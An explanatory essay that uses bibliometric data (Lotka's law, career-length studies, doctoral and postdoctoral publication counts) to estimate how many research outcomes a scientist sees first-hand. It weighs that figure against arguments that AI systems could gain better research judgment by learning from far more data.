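# How many research outcomes a scientist sees first-hand in a career, and what that number says about AI learning research judgment

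## What scientists learn from their own projects, and why the number matters for AI

Research taste, or research judgment, is the ability to tell which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. Scientists have long prized it, and students have mostly tried to learn it by working alongside someone who has it. In recent years the term has also become common in debates about artificial intelligence, where some writers argue that AI systems will come to have better taste than any human scientist because they can learn from vastly more research results than one person sees in a lifetime. Publication records can be used to estimate how many projects a scientist sees through to a result first-hand. For most careers, the number is probably in the dozens.

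### The decisions that taste covers

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know why a language model gets worse at arithmetic after extra training on conversation. She has to decide whether the question deserves a year of work and whether she has enough computing power to answer it. She thinks of several explanations and must choose which to test first. Her first experiment shows an unexpected drop in a skill she wasn't studying, which may be a discovery or a bug. Four months in, her favourite explanation has failed two tests, and she must either drop it or try one more variation. No rule settles these decisions. Research taste is what lets an experienced supervisor look at the same situation, advise her to drop the explanation, and usually be right.

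Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand what goes on inside neural networks), defined taste about this broadly in a 2025 essay. He includes all the intuitions behind decisions where feedback is slow and the options are open-ended, such as which anomalies to pursue, how to design an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses, and which of many messy findings to write up. He traces taste to gut feeling, explicit knowledge of the field, a sense of which problems matter, and conviction, though he is wary of conviction because people tend to become confident long before they become right.

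People who forecast AI progress use a tighter definition of taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update to the forecasts behind the scenario AI 2027, breaks it into setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. The distinction affects the count because a scientist often learns within hours or days that an experiment was a bad choice, but may need months or years to learn the same about a problem. A career therefore has room for thousands of lessons about experiments and far fewer about problems.

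### Taste as something people train

Nanda compares a new researcher's intuition to a neural network before training. It starts out badly set up and improves only with varied, high-quality examples, which for a researcher are research outcomes. He thinks talent plays a part in research taste but that people mostly learn it. He says taste is one of the hardest research skills to learn because "you just don't get that much data".

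When data are scarce, a researcher can learn more from each project or look for more examples. To learn more from a project, they can write down a prediction before the result arrives, then work out whether luck, execution or judgment explains any miss. A failed project provides much more information than the fact that it failed. More examples mostly come from other people. A good mentor gives answers directly, which Nanda compares to supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer. Learning from one's own projects is closer to reinforcement learning, where the learner acts, waits, and eventually gets a reward or doesn't. Published papers also provide examples, but they are a skewed sample because successful results are more likely to be published.

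Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, makes much the same point in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. He calls taste probably the hardest skill to develop and blames slow feedback. In one exercise he recommends, the student lists problems that might be important and a mentor rates each from one to ten. In an afternoon, the student can get feedback on a dozen problems that would have taken many years to get by doing the projects. But the ratings are only the mentor's opinions, and the student learns any blind spots the mentor has.

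Both men are drawing on their own experience of learning and mentoring, and neither offers a measurement. The comparison with an untrained network also leaves out prior knowledge, which is what a learner knows before seeing the examples in question. A new doctoral student has had about two decades of education, which reduces the number of examples she needs. A network at the start of training has no prior knowledge, but a language model already trained on much of the scientific literature does, so the comparison fits today's AI systems no better than it fits the student.

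### The data-volume argument

If a shortage of data limits human taste, a learner with plenty of data should do better. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that automated AI researchers would read every machine learning paper, think deeply about every experiment their laboratory had ever run, learn from each of their copies in parallel, and accumulate "the equivalent of millennia of experience". Their developers could also train them to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments.

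Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading AI company who spent months proposing experiments, only to hear from a supervisor, a senior researcher, that there was no need to run them because the results were already predictable. He says the supervisor had learned what would work from years of messing around with models, and a machine could have many more years of such experience.

Laid out as premises, the data-volume argument runs like this:

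1. A scientist learns from few research outcomes at first hand in a career.
2. An AI system can learn from far more.
3. The outcomes available to the AI system are of the same kind as the scientist's, so they can teach the same thing.
4. The AI system's sample efficiency (how much a learner improves per example seen) is not so much lower that the advantage in numbers disappears.

The conclusion is that AI can match or pass human research judgment.

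The number of outcomes a scientist learns from matters because it determines how much less a machine can learn from each example and still match the scientist. Suppose a scientist learns from *H* outcomes and a machine from *M*, and the machine needs *k* examples to learn what the scientist learns from one. The machine learns more only if *k* is less than *M*/*H*. If *H* is 50 and *M* is 50,000, *k* must be below 1,000. Now suppose the scientist also learns from papers, seminars and mentors, and that this raises *H* to the equivalent of 5,000 outcomes. Then *k* must be below 10. These figures are made up, but they show why *H* needs estimating and why it matters which sources of learning it includes.

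The arithmetic also assumes that the outcomes are all of the same kind, which is probably the weakest of the four claims. Aschenbrenner's millions of machine learning experiments would mostly be small and quick, while a scientist's few dozen outcomes are whole projects, each containing hundreds of small experiments. Comparing a person's projects with a machine's experiments overstates the machine's advantage, because the supervisor in the anecdote had also run a great many small experiments. A fair comparison would count projects for both or experiments for both. Papers also leave out most of what failed, and they seldom explain why the researchers chose one experiment over the others they had in mind.

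It is also difficult to get reliable answers to train on. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind AI 2027, suggest exercises such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or asking a model whose training data end six months ago to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They concede that the ground truth for grading such answers "seems really hard to get". They also give a 30% chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would need new science, beyond better training exercises. One reason they give is that a research scientist may need data-efficient learning in a way that a research engineer does not.

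That worry is about sample efficiency, and it persists. In the December 2025 update, Daniel Kokotajlo names data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning while at work) as the two limits on current AI that he finds especially plausible. He adds that human-level data efficiency might be only a few years off.

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about research as a form of exploration, makes a more careful version of the case. He agrees that an AI system's total observations could far exceed those of the longest-lived human expert, since copies can share directly what each has seen and a great many copies can work at once. But he thinks no amount of cleverness removes the need for experience, because nobody is born with a feel for how an unfamiliar material will behave. Choosing better experiments, on his view, takes at least one of the following:

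- a large increase in experimental observations
- superhuman sample efficiency in acquiring taste
- an extreme amount of deliberation on top of weak taste

He expects steeply diminishing returns from deliberation, although very fast thinking might make up for some of that. The data-volume argument assumes that more observations will help.

Sourbut also considers the shortcut of giving an AI system existing scientists' research logs or interviews with them. Such a system should be compared with the pooled experience of a whole organisation rather than with the number of outcomes one scientist sees in a career. That pooled experience is larger than any one person's, even if much of it is unwritten and spread across many people. He also points out that research taste becomes outdated as a field changes, which happens quickly in machine learning. A huge archive consists mostly of old results,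 so it can teach less about the next experiment than its size suggests.

Forecasters care about research taste because computing power for experiments is limited, so once AI systems write the code, the speed of AI research depends heavily on the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company would move 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best as it would if they were all as good as its median researcher, with a factor of 3.25 coming from choosing better experiments. The 6.25 is the median answer from eight of their friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is weak evidence of the true gap, though decent evidence of what some insiders believe.

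### Counting direct research outcomes

The unit for estimating a scientist's first-hand experience is the direct research outcome, which is the result of a project the scientist helped to choose or carry out. Failed projects count, and a project that a supervisor proposed and a student ran counts for both of them. Results that a scientist only read about or heard at a seminar are excluded, however much the scientist learned from them, because people who took part in a project know what the alternatives were, what they expected, and what went wrong, and very little of that survives in a talk or a paper.

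Nobody keeps a register of projects, but databases do record papers. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, have argued for decades over how to credit a paper with several authors, and the review *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) stresses that their methods go well beyond the usual choice between two. Three are useful here. Whole counting credits every co-author with one full paper. Fractional counting gives each author of a paper with *k* authors 1/*k* of a paper. First-author counting credits the paper only to the person listed first. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, which uses the name "full counting" for whole counting, work through a paper with five authors:

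| Method | Author listed first | Each of the other four | Total credit for one paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fractional counting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| First-author counting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The counting method can greatly change a scientist's paper count. If she has 30 papers, each by five authors, and is first author on eight of them, whole counting gives her 30 papers, fractional counting six, and first-author counting eight.

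Bibliometricians tend to favour fractional counting. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who argued in 1981 that it was the better method for individual researchers. The review also notes that the two methods can be reconciled by treating whole counting as a measure of participation and fractional counting as a measure of contribution. Participation is the better guide to learning, because five people who watch the same idea fail can each learn the whole lesson, even if each would get less credit for a discovery they shared.

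Whole counting, by contrast, gives too high a number when a co-author supplied one measurement and never heard how the project turned out. First-author counting includes the person who probably did most of the work, but it leaves out the senior scientist who may have chosen the problem, which is the decision that strategic taste is about. It also doesn't work in fields that list authors alphabetically, as Waltman and van Eck note.

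The estimate is papers per year times years of research times the scientist's share in each paper, adjusted for projects that never became papers. Whole counting sets the share at one for every paper. Fractional counting sets it at 1/*k* for a paper with *k* authors, and first-author counting sets it at one if the scientist is first author and zero otherwise.

The adjustment is the hardest part to pin down, because abandoned projects push the number up, while a single project that yields three papers pushes it down. Abandoned projects may also matter out of proportion to their number. Nanda thinks researchers best calibrate their confidence by pursuing an exciting idea and seeing it fail in unexpected ways. Failures of this kind are the outcomes least likely to end up in a database.

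Because the factors multiply, an estimate that is three times too low for any one of them makes the total three times too low. An error of that size would hardly matter if an AI system could train on millions of comparable projects, but the recorded outcomes that researchers have used to train AI judgment so far often number in the thousands. If an AI trains on 5,000 outcomes and a scientist sees 50, the AI can be up to a hundred times less efficient per example and still match the scientist. If the scientist actually sees 150, that margin falls to about thirty-three.

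## How many papers scientists publish in a career

Most people listed in publication databases have published very little. Over ten to sixteen years, authors averaged between three and six papers each, but the median among those who published every year was above ninety. An estimate of scientists' first-hand experience therefore depends heavily on which group it describes.

### Lotka's law

The best-known early count is Alfred J. Lotka's *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926). Lotka, a statistician, used the 1907–1916 index to *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all new work in chemistry. For the 6,891 chemists whose surnames began with A or B, he tallied how many had one entry, how many had two, and so on. He left out companies and credited each joint paper only to its senior author. He then did the same for 1,325 physicists in a short reference book that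 listed only outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900.

The two sources had little in common, but the pattern was almost the same. About a quarter as many people had two entries as had one, and about a ninth as many had three. The general formula, now known as Lotka's law, is:

share of authors with *x* papers = *C* / *xⁿ*

The exponent *n* sets how quickly the numbers fall as the paper count rises, and *C* is the share of authors with exactly one paper. The shares have to add up to 100%, so choosing *n* also fixes *C*. With an exponent of exactly 2, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, which makes *C* equal to 6/π², or about 0.608. Lotka called this case the inverse square law, and it comes close to his chemistry data:

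| Entries in ten years | Chemists | Actual share | Share under the inverse square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1,059 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 493 | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 287 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 to 9 | 577 | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 484 | 7.0% | 6.4% |

Under the inverse square law, about 61% of authors have one paper and about 6% have ten or more. The average is the sum of each paper count times its share of authors. The term for *x* papers is *x* times *C*/*x*², or *C*/*x*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the law has no average unless something limits how much one person can publish. If nobody can have more than 100 papers, the average is about 3.2. With a limit of 1,000 it is about 4.6, and each further tenfold rise adds about 1.4. The median author has one paper with or without a limit.

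The chemists Lotka counted averaged 3.3 entries each over ten years. The most prolific, Abderhalden, had 346. Lotka thought such high counts should perhaps be considered separately, because nobody produces that much unassisted.

### Fitting the exponent

Lotka found the exponent by plotting the number of authors against the number of papers, both on logarithmic scales. On those scales, the formula is a straight line with a downward slope of *n*. He fitted the line by least squares and got 1.888 for chemistry and 2.021 for physics. He used only the first thirty points for chemistry and the first seventeen for physics, because too few people had published each higher number of papers. In chemistry, for example, nobody had 35 papers, one person had 36, one had 37, and four had 38.

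Many later researchers copied this method, which statisticians have since criticized. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) traces the habit of fitting straight lines on logarithmic paper back to Lotka, and cites a 2009 critique by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who found such fits unreliable. Cutting off the tail also hid the worst of the problem, because the extreme values make the fit difficult.

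For the chemists, the choice of method matters little. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted the full data in five ways and got exponents between 1.81 and 1.97. The highest came from maximum likelihood, which treats each chemist as a separate draw and picks the exponent that makes the actual counts most probable. The plain law gets the shape of the curve slightly wrong, and Smolinsky got a much better fit by adding a factor that gradually shrinks the predicted share of chemists as the number of papers rises, halving it for every 40 papers. This version predicts only about a third as many chemists with 100 papers as the plain law does, and it gives a finite average without any artificial limit. He cautions that with almost 7,000 data points a statistical test will detect even small differences, so the plain law remains a fair rough description.

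Other literatures follow the same general shape with different exponents. In *Dependence of Lotka's law parameters on the scientific area*, Pulgarín (2012) used whole counting to fit Lotka's law to 90 sets of authors from Scopus, a large publication database. The sets covered ten fields and fourteen countries between 2000 and 2009. The exponents ran from 1.63 for veterinary medicine in Turkey to 3.57 for social sciences in Mexico, and the share of authors with a single paper ran from 45% to 89%. Over the decade, the most prolific author in Spanish pharmacology had 1,004 papers, while nobody in Mexican social science had more than twelve. Papers in the social sciences and humanities had fewer authors each, which Pulgarín thinks may explain the steeper curves in those fields. In astronomy, according to *Accuracy of simple, initials-based methods for author name disambiguation* (2013), long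 author lists put the same people on more papers and flatten the curve.

*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) finds an exponent of 2.84 for the literature on artificial intelligence. That exponent implies that 81% of authors have one paper, fewer than 1% have ten or more, and the average is only about 1.5. *Lotka's Law of Scientific Productivity Across the Research Disciplines* (2026), a review of 155 such tests, concludes that researchers often report a fit. The law fits the people who wrote those 155 papers less well, because only 9% of them wrote more than one.

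### A literature over a period is not a career

Lotka's chemistry data covered only the decade from 1907 to 1916. A chemist who published his first paper in 1916 and forty more by 1950 would count as having one paper. So would a chemist near the end of a long career who published only once during that decade. Lotka's physics data came from a book that covered all of history but left out work its compiler thought unimportant.

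The average number of papers per author depends on the length of the period counted, even if everyone publishes at the same rate throughout. In Pulgarín's data, authors in Israeli chemical engineering averaged 1.72 papers in 2000–2004 and 1.65 in 2005–2009, but 1.95 over the whole decade, because some of them published in both halves. Smolinsky suspects that Lotka's law is a by-product of people publishing at different rates for different lengths of time. Measuring those rates and lengths directly is a better way to find out how many papers a person accumulates.

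In *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the records of 7.9 million scientists in the Web of Science, another large publication database. About 1.5 million of them had publishing careers that ended between 1955 and 2010. In this group, men had published 13.2 papers on average and women 9.6. Both published about 1.3 papers a year, but the men's careers lasted 11.0 years on average and the women's 9.3. Most of the gap in total papers came from this difference in career length. The gap fell from 31% to 7.8% when Huang and colleagues paired each woman with a man from the same discipline whose career was equally long.

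Multiplying the average annual rate by the average career length gives 14.5 papers for men and 12.4 for women, more than either group actually published on average. This is probably because people with short careers can have high annual rates. Someone who published two papers in a single year and then left has a rate of two papers a year, which counts as much in the average as the rate of someone who published for three decades. The average of 1.3 papers a year is therefore not a reliable guide to how many papers a scientist publishes over a long career.

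The sample also leaves out many long careers. Huang and colleagues treated a career as finished if no paper appeared after 2010. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) objects that this excludes everyone who continued to publish after that year. If two chemists started in 1985, the sample would include one who stopped in 1992 but not one who was still publishing in 2012. So for people who entered science in recent decades, the sample contains mostly short careers, and 13.2 and 9.6 are probably too low for those generations. However, Huang and colleagues found similar annual rates in two other databases, which use different methods to match papers to authors.

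### How long scientists keep publishing

Huang and colleagues estimate that about 9.0% of the men who are still publishing in a given year, and 10.8% of the women, publish their last paper that year. If the rate for men stayed at 9% throughout their careers, the average man's career would last 1/0.09, or about eleven years, which is what they found. Half of the men would have stopped publishing after a little over seven years, and about 6% would still be publishing after thirty.

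The risk of leaving probably falls with time, however. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, followed 142,776 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who began publishing in 2000. About a third had stopped within five years and about half within ten. According to *Survivors in science* (2025), about a third of scientists in the same countries are still publishing after 19 years, whereas a constant 9% annual risk would leave only about 17%. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that people who get through the first decade tend to stay for a long time. A large group of scientists then publishes a few papers in a career, a smaller group publishes dozens, and the average falls between the two.

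Early exits seem to have become much more common. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, studied half a century of careers in astronomy, ecology and robotics. Half of the scientists who started in the 1960s had left their field after 35 years, compared with five years for those who started in the 2010s. According to Georgia Tech, Walsh's university, the sample included 71,164 scientists in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics, so the pooled figures mostly reflect astronomy. The 2010s figure rests on a short follow-up, and some people counted as having left may have published again later.

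Milojević and colleagues also found that the share of scientists who spend their whole career as supporting authors, without ever leading a publication, rose from 25% to 60%. These scientists also saw research outcomes first-hand, but many probably had little say in choosing the problem. Neither early productivity nor citations to early work reliably predicted who would stay in science.

Someone who stops publishing may still be doing research. Huang and colleagues point out that people who disappear from the publication databases often continue to work in industry or government, where there is less pressure to publish. A scientist who joins a company after her doctorate might run dozens more projects but publish only four papers in her career. For scientists like her, a paper count can be far lower than the number of outcomes they have seen.

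### Whether scientists publish more than they used to

A shorter career could still contain as many projects if scientists now worked faster. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tested whether individual output has risen. They followed 41,427 researchers who published their first paper between 1900 and 1998 through the first fifteen years of their careers, leaving out anyone who had stopped publishing by then. These researchers published 760,323 papers, or about 18 each, which is 1.2 a year.

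The number of papers per person rose in most disciplines after 1980, but the number of co-authors rose faster. At the start of the century scientists had almost no co-authors, and by the end they averaged between two and seven in every discipline outside the arts and humanities. The increase in papers disappeared when Fanelli and Larivière divided each person's papers by the average number of co-authors, and also when they counted only first-authored papers. Scientists who started in 1998 had about two fewer first-authored papers than those who started in 1950. In chemistry, first-authored papers did rise after 1980, but only from about three to about five per person in fifteen years, so a chemist in this sample who stayed in science led roughly one paper every three years.

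So today's scientists are authors on more papers than their predecessors were, but they lead about as many or slightly fewer. Whether they also see more outcomes first-hand depends on how much a co-author learns from a project that someone else leads.

In astronomy, co-authorship can lead to high career totals. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) covers scientists who signed at least one paper in 2025. Newcomers signed 1.3 papers on average that year. The average rose steadily with experience to almost eight, then declined after about 35 years of activity. An astronomer who followed these averages would sign about 160 papers in 35 years. That is probably too high for a typical long career, because the averages come from different people in a single year and exclude anyone who published nothing in 2025. The average number of co-authors rises from about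 six to about twelve in the first few years of activity.

### Why the average author is the wrong comparison

The data-volume argument is about experienced researchers, like the supervisor in Aschenbrenner's anecdote, but most authors publish only briefly. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, counted 15.2 million author records in Scopus between 1996 and 2011, and 58% of them had papers in only one of those sixteen years. About 1% (150,608) had published in every year, and they wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers.

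The two groups differ enormously in output, and even one missed year makes a large difference:

| Items published, 1996–2011 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in all 16 years | 50 | 94 | 220 | 528 | 122.7 |
| Missed exactly one year | 34 | 53 | 98 | 207 | 62.1 |
| Everyone who missed at least one year | 1 | 1 | 11 | 53 | 4.9 |

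The same concentration appears in Lotka's data. Chemists in the index most often had one entry, but the 7% with ten or more accounted for 46% of all entries, and those with eight or more accounted for half.

The comparison with AI changes by a factor of almost thirty depending on which group of scientists is used. Suppose an AI system has trained on 5,000 recorded outcomes and, for now, that each paper is one outcome. The system has then seen about 1,500 times as many outcomes as Lotka's average chemist, who had 3.3 entries, and 53 times as many as the median scientist among those who published every year, who had 94 items. Using the average author's total would therefore greatly overstate the AI's advantage over scientists who publish every year.

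The continuous publishers don't represent all experienced scientists, because requiring a paper every year selects for people who publish a lot. If a scientist's papers arrived at random at a steady average of two a year, she would have about a 10% chance of publishing every year for sixteen years. At six a year, the chance would be about 96%. So most scientists with ordinary output and long careers miss at least one year and appear in the lower rows of the table, along with millions of people who published once.

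A small survey by the magazine *The Scientist* gives a figure in between. Grimwade's *Publishing Habits* reports that 323 readers had published a median of 27 papers in a median career of 12.5 years, or about 2.2 a year. More than 10% had published 100 or more. The respondents were probably keener on publishing than most, but they resemble working researchers more closely than the average name in a database does.

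Even among scientists who stay, the totals vary widely, and the differences persist. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (Kwiek and Szymula) followed about 324,000 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years and compared each with peers in the same field and at the same career stage. About 60% of those in the top fifth for output early in their careers were still there in mid-career, while only 1.6% of those in the bottom fifth had risen to the top fifth. Because the same people keep publishing more, the gaps between career totals widen. Some of the difference comes from how people choose topics. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) covers 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, among whom specialists published substantially more papers a year than generalists at every stage. A generalist's smaller total may still span a wider range of problems.

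Very high publication totals are a poor measure of how many projects a person has followed. *Too much of a good thing?*, a study of four clinical topics between 2008 and 2012, covers 163,993 researchers, 99% of whom had fewer than 20 publications in those five years. The most prolific researchers had a median of 93, excluding letters and editorials. One of them had published 32 letters, 22 review articles and one clinical trial report. Ioannidis and colleagues counted every kind of item in Scopus. Most were journal articles, but some of the 94 in their table will be reviews and comments, which don't involve a new result.

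### When the database confuses two people

All these counts depend on knowing which papers belong to the same person, and databases often have little more than a name to identify an author. If a database merges three scientists called J. Kim who have twelve papers each, it records one scientist with 36 papers, and the average triples. If a scientist with forty papers changed her surname after the tenth, the database may instead record two people with ten and thirty papers, which halves the average.

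Researchers who identify authors by surname and initials often merge different people into one. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) compared this shortcut with a more careful identification of the same authors and found that it inflated both their paper counts and their numbers of co-authors. Simulations in *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) showed that merging people also pushes the distribution of co-author numbers closer to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If merging affects paper counts in the same way, it may partly explain some of the reported fits to Lotka's law.

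Splitting affects prolific authors more because, according to the 2013 study of initials, someone with fifty papers has many more chances than someone with two to appear once with a middle initial and once without. Each split-off record adds another author with one or two papers, which makes the typical author look even less experienced.

To reduce the risk of merging different people's records, Fanelli and Larivière included only authors with three or more initials, since two people rarely share a surname and three initials. They checked 50 names by hand and found that 47 had correct records, two each included one paper that didn't belong, and one combined the work of three people. They also limited the main analysis to North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, because name confusion is more common elsewhere, particularly for Chinese names. The resulting sample may under-represent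 women, who change their surnames more often than men.

Ioannidis and colleagues relied on Scopus's author records and checked twenty of the continuous publishers by hand. All twenty were real individuals who had published every year, so the median of 94 papers is probably sound. Of twenty records from the other group, thirteen each clearly belonged to one person with no other papers in Scopus, two were fragments of longer records, and five had names too common to identify the person. The median of one paper for that group is therefore a better measure of papers per database record than of papers per person.

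## How many projects fit into doctoral and postdoctoral training

Many scientists first get to choose their problems freely when they start their own research group. Before that, they usually spend five or six years on a doctorate and several more as a postdoc, a temporary researcher who often works in someone else's laboratory. By the time she applies for faculty jobs, a typical biologist has led about six published projects and contributed to about seven others. She probably chose only a few of the problems herself.

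### Papers from a science doctorate

The most detailed counts come from American biomedical programmes. *Dispelling the myth* (Mather, Rowell and colleagues, 2024) counts every paper that 361 Harvard PhDs submitted during their doctorates. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* (Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues, 2018) does much the same for 363 graduates of the University of Colorado. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) uses an exit survey in which 271 new Vanderbilt University PhDs reported their first-author papers. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O’Connell and Cook, 2017) follows all 280 students who entered the University of North Carolina's programme between 2008 and 2010, including those who later left.

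Pezzoni, Mairesse and colleagues (2016) covered a wider range of sciences in *Gender and the Publication Output of Graduate Students*. They matched 933 PhDs from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to the papers they wrote with their advisers. These graduates averaged 0.86 papers a year over 5.5 years, or about 4.7 in total.

| Count by | Students | Mean papers | Mean first-author papers | Share with no papers |
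|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mather and colleagues | Harvard, biomedical | 4.7 | 1.6 | – |
| Tregellas and colleagues | Colorado, biomedical | 3.4 | 1.7 | – |
| Moneta-Koehler and colleagues | Vanderbilt, biomedical | – | 1.8 | – |
| Hall and colleagues | North Carolina, biomedical | – | 1.5 | 14% |
| Pezzoni and colleagues | Caltech, science and engineering | 4.7 | – | 12% |

The four averages for first-author papers are close together, even though the researchers counted in different ways. A typical PhD in these programmes has led one or two projects to publication. At North Carolina, 54% of students had one or two first-author papers and 18% had three or more. Another 15% had papers but were never first author. The 14% with no papers probably include many who dropped out or were still enrolled, so the share of graduates with no papers should be lower.

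The Harvard graduates also had about three papers each that someone else led, though some students on such papers are probably not very close to the work. Larivière (2011), in *On the shoulders of students?*, studied all 27,393 people enrolled in doctoral programmes in Québec between 2000 and 2007. Papers co-authored by a doctoral student averaged 18.9 authors, compared with 9.8 for the province's other papers. Most of the difference came from the natural sciences and engineering, especially physics.

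### Fields where many students publish nothing

Outside the laboratory sciences, it is common to finish a doctorate without publishing. Larivière found that 63% of Québec's doctoral students in health and 40% of those in the natural sciences and engineering had at least one paper, compared with about 10% in the social sciences and 4% in the arts and humanities. These shares are lower than they would be for graduates, because some of the students had only just started. He also relied on the Web of Science, which covers the humanities poorly. But humanities students do publish less, and poor coverage doesn't fully explain their low share, because it affects professors too. Professors in the arts and humanities were 7.4 times as likely as their students to have a paper, compared with 1.1 times in health.

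*Graduate student publishing in the United States* (Scheitle, Stein and DiGregorio, 2026) avoids the coverage problem by surveying students directly, with 1,712 respondents in six fields. Among those in their fifth year or later, about 80% had published at least one article and about 20% had published five or more. Across all years, 52% of political scientists had published nothing, compared with 41% of sociologists and 21% of psychologists. The survey didn't separate first-author papers from others, and some of the articles date from before graduate school. According to *Overemphasis on publications may disadvantage historically excluded groups in STEM*, 40% of 310 North American science trainees had already published when they started.

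The mean can also be a poor guide to the typical student. In philosophy, *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* (LaCroix, 2026) reports a mean of two articles at graduation but a median of one, because a few people had published many articles, including one who had 25. For German medical doctorates, *Publication activities of German junior researchers in academic medicine* gives a mean of 1.5 papers and a median of 0.5, so half the graduates had none. In British medicine, *Medical Theses and Derivative Articles* (2017) cites a study of clinical research at 39 universities in which 47.6% of theses led to no publication that the researchers could find.

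A comparable count for machine learning doctorates is hard to find. In *The Magical Number 3*, Waschke and Gao write that most PhD students aim for three first-author papers, with a lower target in molecular biology and a higher one in machine learning. That is their impression of the norm, and students can fall well short of their targets. The average in the biomedical programmes was about 1.5 first-author papers.

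The nearest measurement is in *Postdocs as Key to Faculty Diversity*, which reports that 23% to 42% of Berkeley doctoral students in the mathematical, physical and computer sciences had submitted a paper in the past year, depending on their gender and ethnic group. So most of these students submitted no papers that year.

### How thesis rules change the count

Some of these differences come from what a student must hand in to graduate. In the natural and medical sciences, a thesis is now often a set of articles, while in the humanities and much of social science it is still a single book-length study. Some programmes also set a minimum number of papers. The ones at North Carolina require one or two as first author, and most of their students finish with that many. *Improving completion rates of students in biomedical PhD programs* finds that theses at the University of Split's medical school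 in Croatia were based on 1.7 articles on average. *Assessment of Productivity and Quality of Publications Derived From Doctoral Theses* reports that medical and pharmacy graduates in a Romanian sample averaged 3.2 first-author papers from their thesis research, and all had at least one.

Publication requirements also differ between countries. Scheitle and colleagues cite a study of 164 Chinese universities, whose programmes often required a publication in an indexed journal and sometimes specified the student's place in the author list. The United States has no national rule. At one American university, fewer than 15% of departments had a programme that required publication, but 45% of the theses examined contained material that students had already published.

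These rules probably affect the number of papers more than the number of projects. A student who needs three articles can sometimes get them from one dataset, so for article-based theses, the number of first-author papers is closer to an upper limit on the published projects a student has led. A historian who spends five years on a monograph and publishes no articles still has one outcome, so a monograph thesis counts as at least one project.

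### Papers by the end of a postdoc

The main evidence for postdocs is *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market* (Fernandes, Sarabipour and colleagues, 2020), which is based on 317 usable responses from people applying for faculty jobs in 2018–2019. Nearly all were postdocs, and 85% were in the life sciences or related fields. The median applicant had 13 papers, six of them as first author, and had been a postdoc for four years. The median paper counts were 16 and seven for men, and 11 and five for women.

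These totals include papers from the doctorate. Subtracting two for those leaves about four first-author papers from the postdoc years, or roughly one a year. Two is reasonable because people who go on to faculty jobs tend to have published more as students. At Colorado, future faculty members averaged 2.25 first-author papers during their doctorates, compared with 1.63 for everyone else.

The North American survey of science trainees gives similar figures. Postdocs averaged 5.1 first-author papers and 5.6 others, while graduate students averaged 1.7 and 2.5. Each extra year as a postdoc was associated with about two more papers. A person who started with the graduate students' total of 4.2 and spent four years as a postdoc would therefore have about 12.6, close to the median of 13 among job applicants. However, the survey compared different people at different stages, and those who publish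 little are more likely to have left before becoming postdocs.

Both surveys mostly describe people who want to stay in research, whereas many medical doctors with PhDs return to treating patients. *Low immediate scientific yield of the PhD among medical doctors* reports a median of seven papers per doctor in the roughly 6.9 years after graduating. The middle half of the doctors published between three and 14 papers, and 3.4% published none.

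Publication records at hiring vary widely from field to field:

- Philosophers had a median of four articles when they got their first permanent job, and a mean of 5.5, according to LaCroix.
- New sociology professors in top American departments had just under five articles on average in 2015–2017, in a study that Scheitle and colleagues cite.
- Psychologists had 14 by the time top-tier colleges hired them, as PsyPost reported.
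- Evolutionary biologists had 22 when they were recruited in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005, in a study that Fernandes and colleagues cite.

The increase in evolutionary biology comes mostly from a longer gap between a biologist's first paper and first faculty job, which grew from 3.25 years to eight. Output per year fell from about 3.8 papers to about 2.8.

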